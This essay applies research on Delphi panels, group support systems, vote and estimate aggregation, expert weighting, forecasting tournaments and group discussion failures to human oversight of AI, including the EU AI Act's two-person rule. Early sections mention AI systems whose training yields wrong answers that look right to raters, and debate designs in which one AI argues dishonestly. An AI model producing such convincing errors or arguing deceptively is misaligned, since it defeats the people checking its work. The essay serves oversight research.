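# What research on groupware and the Delphi method shows about human oversight of AI

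## The oversight problem and the study of groups

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. It depends on the reviewer being able to tell a good result from a bad one. When an AI system writes a proof hundreds of pages long, or changes a large program in thousands of places overnight, a single reviewer may lack the time or knowledge to check the result. One proposed remedy is to organize many reviewers. Since the 1950s, psychologists, forecasters and computer scientists have tested how organizing people into groups affects the quality of their judgment, mostly without AI in mind.

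Reviewing an AI's answers is difficult for several reasons. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that some questions require more specialties than any one person has, or deeper expertise than any human has. Others require more computation than a person can do in the time available. An advanced system may also give wrong answers that look right without intending to deceive, because a system that learns from human ratings may have no standard of truth other than how highly people rate its answers. Such errors are especially hard for a reviewer to catch because training tends to remove whatever would have made people suspicious.

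Researchers use the name *scalable oversight* for methods meant to keep human checking reliable as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. Every such method competes with *deference*, which means accepting the AI system's answer without an independent check. Deference takes little effort and is hard to beat when the system is strong. Suppose a system answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, and a review panel corrects three of the five errors but also overturns six correct answers. The panel has lowered the number of correct answers to 92. It might still be worth having if the three errors it corrected were dangerous and the six it introduced were harmless.

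*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar where lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists met to work out what makes oversight effective. According to the report, the overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A law can grant the power, and an employer can choose people with suitable intentions. A more capable system reduces the overseer's access to the facts, but a group might restore some of it by pooling what its members know.

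Overseers also do different jobs. Some judge finished outputs, as a referee does, usually with time to think. Others watch an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself in many steps) and, like control-room operators, have to notice trouble while there is still time to step in. Others set rules in advance for what a system may do and when it must ask, and there may be no correct answer to score their decisions against. Most experiments on groups gave people a fixed question with a known answer, so they bear most directly on judging finished outputs, less on watching an agent, and least on setting rules.

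### Two research traditions

The older tradition began around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked largely for the US Air Force. Its researchers wanted to make better use of expert opinion where there was little hard evidence, and one early exercise concerned strategic bombing. Dalkey (1967) argued in *Delphi* that equally competent advisers give different answers on such matters, so a decision-maker who picks one of them is gambling. The usual alternative is a committee, but the member who talks most tends to sway it, and studies had found no significant correlation between a member's influence and that member's competence in the problem. Irrelevant talk and pressure to compromise also make a committee's answers worse. RAND developed Delphi to avoid these problems. In this procedure, panelists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise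 their own over several rounds. As of 1967, Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision.

The other tradition kept the meeting and tried to fix its problems with software. *Groupware* is software that helps people work together. A *group support system* (GSS) is groupware for judgment and decision-making, with features such as parallel typing and voting. Hiltz, Dufner and colleagues note in *Distributed Group Support Systems* that other researchers used the terms "group decision support systems" or "electronic meeting systems" for much the same thing. According to *History and Future Development of Group Support Systems*, the idea goes back to the 1970s but took its familiar form only in the late 1980s, and two university systems, Software Aided Meeting Management at Minnesota and GroupSystems at Arizona, date from 1987.

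Research on Delphi and groupware overlapped from early on. Dalkey mentioned Delphi exercises run on online computers. In *EMAIL and group communications*, Turoff recalls that his 1975 book on Delphi with Harold Linstone ended with a chapter on online group communication and the prospects for online Delphis. Turoff later co-authored work on group support systems with Hiltz.

### What to measure a group against

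Both traditions started from the suspicion that groups waste what their members know. The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave that suspicion a form in 1972:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the group could achieve with the resources its members bring. Process loss is the shortfall that comes from working together, through poor coordination, for example, or slackening effort. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don’t Work*, remembers watching Steiner write the equation on the board in a graduate course and wondering why it had no term for the benefits of interaction. Hackman and Morris supplied one in 1975, as Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, relate:

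actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses + process gains

A *process gain* is an improvement that comes from members interacting and that they would not get by pooling separate work. Researchers dispute whether such gains occur often enough to matter. By 1998 Hackman had concluded that the evidence did not justify a separate term for them. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck keep the term and allow for gains in members' motivation and individual capability. They rule out gains from coordination, but only by definition, because their measure of a group's potential already assumes the best possible combination of members' work. They concede that this assumption may overestimate what groups could do and so make real groups look worse than they are.

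To find a group's potential, an experimenter measures how the members, or similar people, perform alone, and then combines those results on paper. The right way to combine them depends on the task:

- In an *additive* task, such as listing ideas, the potential is the sum of what the members produce separately.
- In a *disjunctive* task the group must settle on one proposal, as in solving a problem, and the potential is the best member's result.
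- In a *conjunctive* task everyone must succeed, as when roped climbers cross an overhang, and the potential is the weakest member's result.

Oversight includes additive, disjunctive and conjunctive tasks. Listing the faults in a program is additive once someone removes the duplicates. Deciding whether a proof holds is disjunctive, because one reviewer who finds the gap is enough, provided the others accept it. Guarding a system is conjunctive when each reviewer covers a different part and one missed intrusion compromises the whole.

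An AI system that outperforms every reviewer may make errors that even the best reviewer cannot find alone, and a group will still miss them if all it does is eliminate process losses. Without better tools, the group can find such errors only if the reviewers see something together that none would see alone, which is a process gain, or if the task can be divided into pieces small enough for each reviewer to grasp. Checking is often easier than producing, which eases the problem somewhat, since a reviewer who could never have written a proof may still be able to follow it.

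Studies of groups use four benchmarks, some much harder to beat than others. The *average member* is the typical result of one member working alone. The *best member* is the result of whoever did best alone, though who that was is often known only afterwards. The *statistical group* is the mean or median of judgments made without any interaction. A *nominal group* consists of people who work separately and whose results the experimenter then pools, for instance by merging their lists. When the results are numerical estimates, pooling them gives the statistical group.

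Suppose four reviewers check a database that an AI system has compiled. It contains 100 wrong entries, but the reviewers don't know the number. Working alone from samples, they estimate it at 60, 90, 120 and 150. They then meet, argue and settle on 115. They also search for the wrong entries. Working alone, they find 8, 7, 5 and 4, which makes 18 different entries after duplicates are removed. Four comparable reviewers searching together for the same length of time find 13.

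| | Error of the estimate | Wrong entries located |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 30 | 6 |
| Best member | 10 | 8 |
| Statistical group | 5 | does not apply |
| Nominal group | same as statistical group | 18 |
| Group that met | 15 | 13 |

Meeting looks successful at both estimating and locating when the group is compared with its average member. The group outperforms its best member at locating but not at estimating. Pooling the members' separate work gives better results than meeting on both tasks.

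Beating the average member is therefore weak evidence for a group method. The mean of several estimates can never be further from the truth than the members are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Dalkey listed a similar truism for the median, which is always at least as good as the answers of half the respondents. In the example, the median is 105, which is closer to 100 than either 120 or 150. Dalkey also pointed out that a group has at least as much misinformation available to it as any of its members, a truism he thought people usually overlooked when they praised groups.

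Different comparisons also partly explain a puzzle that Hackman describes. Management books reported large benefits from teams, such as Xerox plants with work teams that were supposedly 30 percent more productive than conventional plants. In experiments, however, teams usually did worse than the combined contributions of their members working separately. The books compared units that had teams with units that did not, and those units also differed in technology, managers and labor markets. The experiments avoided these differences but took place in laboratories, where groups may be too constrained to show what they can do. Hackman had hoped to find better results in real organizations, but in a study of 33 work groups, he and his colleagues found perhaps four that were effective. He came to think that the general question of whether teams improve performance has no answer, and that how people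 set up and support a team matters far more than the fact that it is a team.

### How the question reached AI alignment

Irving and Askell brought these questions to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. They were starting the research at the AI company OpenAI, and when they announced the essay, they advertised full-time jobs there for social scientists. They argue that the quality of human judgments limits the quality of AI systems trained on them, and that machine-learning researchers have no special skill in measuring or improving human judgment.

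Their worked example is *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judge, who knows less than either, picks a winner. They hoped that the most convincing strategy would be honesty, since an honest debater can keep pointing out flaws in a false account. The judge could then reach correct answers that he or she would never have found alone. Their intuition was that debate would correct errors if the judge's ability was above some threshold and amplify them if it was below, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

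AI systems in 2019 could not yet hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play every part. They had tried this informally, with experts debating a question in theoretical computer science before lay judges. In one trial, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions during the debate, which fixed the problem. Two informal trials prove little, but the failure illustrates a weakness of voting. If ten readers of the transcript had misread the question in the same way, a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake, while one clarifying question could have corrected it.

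The last of the seven questions that Irving and Askell put to social scientists is whether teams would be better judges if individuals are not good enough. They suggest majority votes, discussion and peer review, and give Delphi as an example of a structured team. They warn that voting can strengthen judgments that are slightly worse than chance as readily as good ones. They modeled the research on Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals, and better still in teams. They hoped to find, train or assemble similar "superjudges," but had no data on teams of judges.

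Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg have since made a similar case for the related research on how people supervise imperfect automation. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe, they reviewed decades of this work and argued that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are not new.

### The oversight duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and certain safety components of regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of July 2026, requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of *automation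 bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

Only one paragraph of Article 14 requires more than one person. A deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Group researchers would call this a nominal group of two with a unanimity rule, and a false match gets through only if both people miss it. The degree of protection depends on how independent the two are. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organization and one of them to be the person operating the system. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration,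 border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by name, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Article 14 sets no minimum accuracy for overseers, and beyond the two-person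 rule it gives no guidance on how several overseers should combine their judgments.

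## What adding more independent reviewers can and cannot do

Suppose each of the two reviewers the AI Act requires misses one false match in ten. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the same blurred photographs mislead both, the second reviewer catches none of the false matches the first missed. How much a larger panel achieves, when its members work separately and someone pools their results, also depends on whether their mistakes have unrelated causes.

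### Averaging estimates

Suppose n reviewers estimate the same quantity, such as the number of wrong entries in a database. Each reviewer's error is the sum of a shared bias b and an individual error that varies from person to person, with mean zero and variance s². The shared bias might arise because all the reviewers overlook the same kind of wrong entry. The individual errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, and a positive r means that reviewers tend to err in the same direction on a given question.

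The group's average is off by b plus the mean of the n varying parts. To get the variance of that mean, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n²:

variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

mean squared error = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the part s²(1 − r)/n shrinks as the group grows. The terms b² and rs² stay the same however many people join. With s = 30, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) develops like this:

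| Reviewers | No bias, no correlation | b = 10, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 |
| 4 | 15 | 21 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 100 | 3 | 17 |
| No limit | 0 | 17 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, leaving bias aside, n reviewers are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent reviewers, which never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.2, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five.

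Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, estimated how large these parts were for people who forecast world events in a four-year tournament. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Removing all noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcome, would have cut an ordinary forecaster's score roughly in half. Removing bias would have cut it by about a quarter, and missing information accounted for the rest.

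Averaging forecasts helps mainly by reducing noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, drew random crowds of 5 to 75 people from the same tournament and averaged their forecasts. When untrained people working alone forecast 30 days ahead, averaging improved the score by about 0.07 by reducing noise but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 improved the score only slightly more and did not fix the bias. On other material, groups can keep improving for longer as they grow. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that error was still falling at 29 members, the largest group tested.

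Averaging can add bias because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. When an event is nearly certain, estimates have little room to err toward certainty, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. Averaging can also lose information. Suppose two reviewers each start at even odds that a proof is flawed, find unrelated reasons to doubt it, and raise their estimates to 80%. Their combined evidence supports about 94%, but the average stays at 80%. Statistical methods that push the average away from 50% can recover some of the lost information. In the tournament data, one such method beat simple averaging, but its advantage disappeared when nearly all the forecasters came from one team and so already shared their evidence. An organizer therefore needs to know whether reviewers disagree because they have seen different evidence or because some of them have read the same evidence carelessly.

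### Voting on yes-or-no questions

Many review decisions are yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a proof holds, rather than estimates. The classic result for such questions is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a choice between two options by majority vote. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

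With 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. By the same theorem, if voters do even slightly worse than a coin toss on some class of questions, adding enough of them makes the majority almost always wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

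Even when the assumptions hold, deferring to an accurate AI system is hard to beat. If each voter is right 60% of the time, it takes a panel of about 65 to match an AI system that is right 95% of the time.

The assumptions rarely hold, though. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that the assumption of voter independence is notoriously violated and leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. From premises they consider defensible, they prove the weaker result that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. For example, suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of judging a proof correctly, except that one proof in five contains a plausible but false step, which lowers the chance to 20%. The average reviewer is right 60% of the time, as before. A majority vote of 11 reviewers is right about 74% of the time, but no panel gets past 80%, because larger panels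 are more likely to accept the false step in the proofs that contain one.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019) argues that competence and independence are in fundamental tension, and the example illustrates why. Across all the proofs, the reviewers are competent on average but not independent, because a misleading proof tends to fool them together. If we consider only the misleading proofs, the reviewers are independent again but no longer competent.

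### Searching for flaws

Finding a flaw takes only one person. If each of n independent reviewers catches a given flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of catching any given flaw, together they catch about 97% of flaws. This is the best case for adding people, because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching any given flaw in one half of the set, and that no reviewer ever catches the flaws in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30% of flaws on average, but ten of them together find only about 50%.

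| Reviewers | Every flaw caught with probability 0.3 | Half with probability 0.6, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

The half of the flaws that nobody catches is a *shared blind spot*, meaning errors that all or most reviewers miss for the same reason, so adding reviewers does not reveal them. Testing reviewers one at a time cannot distinguish the two columns, because a single reviewer catches the same share of flaws in both. Comparing the reviewers' lists of flaws helps a little. The share of flaws that two reviewers both catch is 9% in the first column and 18% in the second. Software inspectors use such overlaps to estimate how many faults remain undetected, but flaws that no reviewer can see do not show up in these estimates.

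When reviewers share a blind spot, who is added matters more than how many are added. An eleventh reviewer like the first ten adds practically nothing. A specialist from another field who misses everything the others catch, but catches each hidden flaw with probability 0.3, raises the share of flaws caught from 50% to 65%. Tested alone, that specialist would catch only 15% of flaws and look worse than the other reviewers.

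People who review a system trained on human ratings are likely to have blind spots, because training tends to remove the errors that raters notice. Ten reviewers with the same background as the raters would mostly be looking for flaws that people like them have already missed.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of ten reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound results, at least one of them will object to about 40% of sound results. Requiring a majority to reject a result would remove nearly all the false alarms, but if each reviewer catches 30% of flawed results, it would also cut the panel's detection rate from 97% to about 5%. Someone therefore has to work out which objections are right, because counting them works poorly.

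### Weighting experts by their record

Everyone has counted equally so far. An organizer who knows which reviewers are more accurate can do better by giving them more weight, and the most thoroughly tested way of doing so with experts is one that Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Analysts have used Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, for nuclear safety, ice sheets and food-borne disease, and during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

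1. Experts answer the questions of real interest, along with *calibration questions* from the same field. They do not know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
2. The analyst scores each expert's *statistical accuracy*, roughly the probability that someone whose ranges really were 90% ranges would do this badly by chance. If seven of ten true values fall outside the ranges, that probability is about nine in a million.
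3. The analyst also scores *informativeness*, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Without it, an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges.
4. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight at all.
5. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions on the questions of interest.

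In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts answered a calibration question about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). The correct answer was 200, but the simple average of the experts' median estimates was 533. Combining their full probability distributions and taking the median of the result gave a number close to 200, with or without performance weights.

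Cooke and colleagues analyzed 49 studies since 2006, with 580 calibration questions and 530 experts whom the organizers had chosen for their credentials. About three quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level. The differences between experts were too large to be luck. The researchers reshuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If only chance were involved, about two of the 49 real panels should have had higher average accuracy than 95% of their reshuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that perhaps a fifth of the panels had no real differences between experts to exploit.

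It is harder to establish whether the weights help on new questions. The usual test sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the result on the others. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the product of the two scores in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Its statistical accuracy was somewhat lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting.

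*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes earlier tests that disagreed. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found performance weighting ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Other researchers later did two more analyses, of which one favored the method and the other was inconclusive. Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against performance weighting, because it takes credit away from the experts who got that question right. The objection is sound, and a larger analysis that tried every way of splitting the questions in 62 studies did favor the method. Still, Cooke is an author of both reviews cited here. The method can also fail, as in one study on San Diego where performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions were used to set them.

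Much of the benefit doesn't depend on weighting experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates and found that averaging the experts' middle values typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. For a review panel, this suggests asking reviewers how sure they are before trying to rank them.

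### Training and selecting forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, which Irving and Askell took as their model, tested whether an organizer can improve the judges themselves. It competed against other university groups in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

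The project randomly assigned people to different training and working conditions. Training took about 45 minutes. The more effective version taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in online teams. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, whom it called *superforecasters*, into five teams.

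The table gives average Brier scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues' version of the score is twice the one above, so a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
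| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Forecasters were randomly assigned to training and teams, so the estimates of those effects are fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters in the last row were instead selected for performing well. If luck had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back toward the average in the second year, but they did not. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same for a further year. But the superforecasters also worked with one another and put in far more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams, so the table cannot separate the effects of skill, teammates and effort.

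The project's designers meant the training to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues compared the groups 30 days before each outcome and concluded that the training worked almost entirely by making forecasts less noisy. They also attributed about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals to lower noise. The clearest evidence of reduced bias came from teamwork. Teams had instructions to question one another's reasoning and avoid groupthink, so here discussion reduced an error that averaging does not remove.

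Good forecasters can still be wrong together. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with how often such events had happened, and went lower over time. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which the organizers counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The low forecasts may well have been reasonable, but the most skilled forecasters had all moved in the same direction.

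### Where the test questions come from

Cooke's method and the Good Judgment Project both need questions with known answers. In the project's forecasting tournament, the answers came from later events, so nobody had to know more than the forecasters. Cooke's analysts look for measurements that someone has made but not published, or will soon make. Finding good ones requires knowing the subject well, and the organizers of a 2018 study on ice sheets spent more time agreeing on the questions than generating them. When an AI system knows more than the people grading it, there are fewer places to find known answers.

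Events can still test some of an AI's output, regardless of who reviews it. A program runs or crashes, and a forecast comes true or fails. But these results can take years to arrive, and some flaws never become visible, as when nobody exploits a security hole and the code looks sound.

Organizers can also use older or easier problems that people have already solved, provided the reviewers have not seen the solutions. They then have to assume that reviewers who do well on those problems will do well on the harder ones. Even Cooke's method has little direct evidence for this assumption. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that people turn to experts when other data do not exist, which makes the experts' accuracy hard to measure. The validation studies therefore show that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others, but mostly leave open whether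 it predicts performance on the questions for which the experts were consulted.

A third source is planted flaws, where someone inserts errors into sound work and counts how many the reviewers find. This gives quick results and exposes careless reviewers, but people can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. In the blind-spot example, if all the planted flaws came from the visible half, ten reviewers would catch more than 99.9% of them while missing half of the real ones. Weighting the reviewers by their scores would make the panel worse if it removed the specialist who could see the other half. Flaws that a panel missed and someone else later found make better test questions because they come from the blind spot, but an organizer has to wait for them and may never collect many.

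## What groups lose when their members talk

After a panel pools its members' separate findings, the members usually meet to discuss which findings are right. In discussion, one reviewer can explain a flaw that the others missed or show that an objection rests on a misreading, which pooling alone cannot do. But meetings also have drawbacks, and psychologists have measured several of them by changing one feature of a meeting at a time.

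### Waiting for a turn

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. The group had to follow the rules of *brainstorming*: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and criticize none. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim and found that nominal groups of four, whose members had worked alone, produced almost twice as many different ideas as groups of four that met. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

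Most of the loss occurs because only one person can speak at a time, an effect known as *production blocking*. To isolate it, Diehl and Stroebe had 60 psychology students brainstorm for 15 minutes, in sets of four, about how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sets talked around a table, and in others each student worked alone. In the remaining sets, students sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and four lights that showed who was speaking. In two of these conditions, students could speak only when nobody else was speaking, and they could hear the others through earphones in just one of the two. In a third, they could ignore the lights.

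| Condition | Different ideas per set of four |
|---|---|
| Around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Alone | 106 |

Having to wait while others spoke cut students' output by about half or more, even when they could not hear one another. Students who could not hear the others cannot have been distracted by their ideas and had no reason to fear the group's reaction. Time was not short either, since the groups that met talked for only 73% of the session. Each condition had just three sets of students, but the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

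Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they stop developing new ones while they wait to speak. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed a similar mechanism and tested it by simulating these delays for individuals at computer terminals. A review panel can avoid much of this loss if each member lists flaws in writing before the meeting. Meeting software that lets everyone type at once also removes the wait.

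### Effort, fear and conformity

People often try less hard in a group than they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* points out that in typical cases, such as a tug-of-war, the members share responsibility for failure and nobody can single one of them out. Being hard to identify is only part of the cause, because people also try less hard when they feel dispensable. In a 1982 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe, Harkins and Petty asked people to write possible uses for an object on cards and drop them into a common box, so that nobody could tell who had written what. People who thought each member had a different object wrote more ideas than people who thought everyone had the same one.

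Diehl and Stroebe tested how much of the brainstorming loss comes from reduced effort. They told some of 48 schoolboys that each boy's ideas would be assessed separately, and the others that only the total for their group of four would be. Separate assessment raised output from 24 ideas to 32 in groups that met, and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups, whose members worked alone. Under both kinds of assessment, groups that met produced less than half as many ideas as nominal groups.

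Brainstorming is easy, though, and people loaf more when the work is hard. Checking a long proof is hard, and a reviewer who knows that nine others are reading the same 200 pages has a reason to skim. If ten independent reviewers relax and each catch 10% of flaws instead of 30%, the share they catch together falls from about 97% to about 65%.

Fear of making a bad impression also keeps people quiet, and the usual remedy is anonymity. When Diehl and Stroebe had students brainstorm alone, they averaged about 47 ideas per topic. The average fell to about 26 if the students believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that psychology classes would watch a video of them. A further experiment combined both threats and compared groups that met with nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas pooled. The nominal groups still produced 72 ideas and the real groups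 38, so this fear cannot be the main reason why brainstorming groups do badly. Members of a review panel may have more to fear, though, because the panel exists to criticize, while the rules of brainstorming forbid criticism.

Conformity can lead people to give wrong answers to questions they would get right alone. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several accomplices had named the same wrong line. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, but after hearing the accomplices they answered wrongly about a third of the time. They made far fewer errors when one accomplice gave the right answer. Reviewers of a difficult proof have more reason to conform than Asch's subjects did, because they cannot be sure of what they see.

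Groups also tend to follow whoever talks most, a complaint Dalkey had made about committees. In a 1958 experiment, Henry Riecken gave either the most or the least talkative member of each group a hint about a good solution. Groups accepted the solution more often when the most talkative member had the hint. A panel that adds a specialist to catch what its other members would miss may therefore gain little if the specialist is quiet.

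### Hidden profiles

Even a group that is hard-working, fearless and polite can make a bad decision because of how its members' knowledge overlaps. Suppose three reviewers must recommend one of two AI-written programs, A or B, to a hospital. Of nine equally important facts, six favor A and three favor B. All three reviewers know the facts that favor B. Each also knows two facts favoring A that the others do not.

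| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Reviewer 2 | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| Reviewer 3 | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3 | B |
| All facts together | a1 to a6 | b1, b2, b3 | A |

Each reviewer counts three facts to two in favor of B, so they would all vote for B, which is the wrong choice. Averaging their ratings would also favor B. This is a *hidden profile*, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. The reviewers have to talk to solve it.

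Talking may not be enough to show a group which option is better, even if nobody is biased. Suppose each of three reviewers mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time. To see that A is better, a reviewer must hear at least two of the four facts for A that the others hold, which has about a 35% chance of happening.

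*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the experiment that most later studies copy. Students in groups of four chose among three fictitious candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups every member read all the points, while in others each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. The experimenters warned members of these latter groups that their colleagues might have different information. Everyone handed back the descriptions before the discussion.

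When all members had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the experimenters had divided the facts among members. Discussion mostly confirmed what members already thought. Across all the groups, when at least three of the four members preferred the same candidate beforehand, that candidate won in 30 of 31 cases. After the discussion, members remembered more good points about the winner, but they had read most of these before it began.

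Experienced decision-makers have done no better than students, who may not care much which imaginary president they choose. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar hiring task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations, in groups of three. Eight other board members who saw all the facts had each easily picked the best candidate. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, only eight (19%) picked that candidate. When a majority of a group agreed on a candidate beforehand, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time. The groups were fairly confident and satisfied, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

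Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when all members had all the facts.

### Why groups miss the better option

One explanation is that groups prefer to discuss what everyone already knows. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) had teams of three physicians diagnose hypothetical cases. Facts known to all three came up more often and earlier than facts known to only one. Other people can confirm a shared fact, which makes it more credible. Members also repeat shared facts more, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people's inability to discount repetition.

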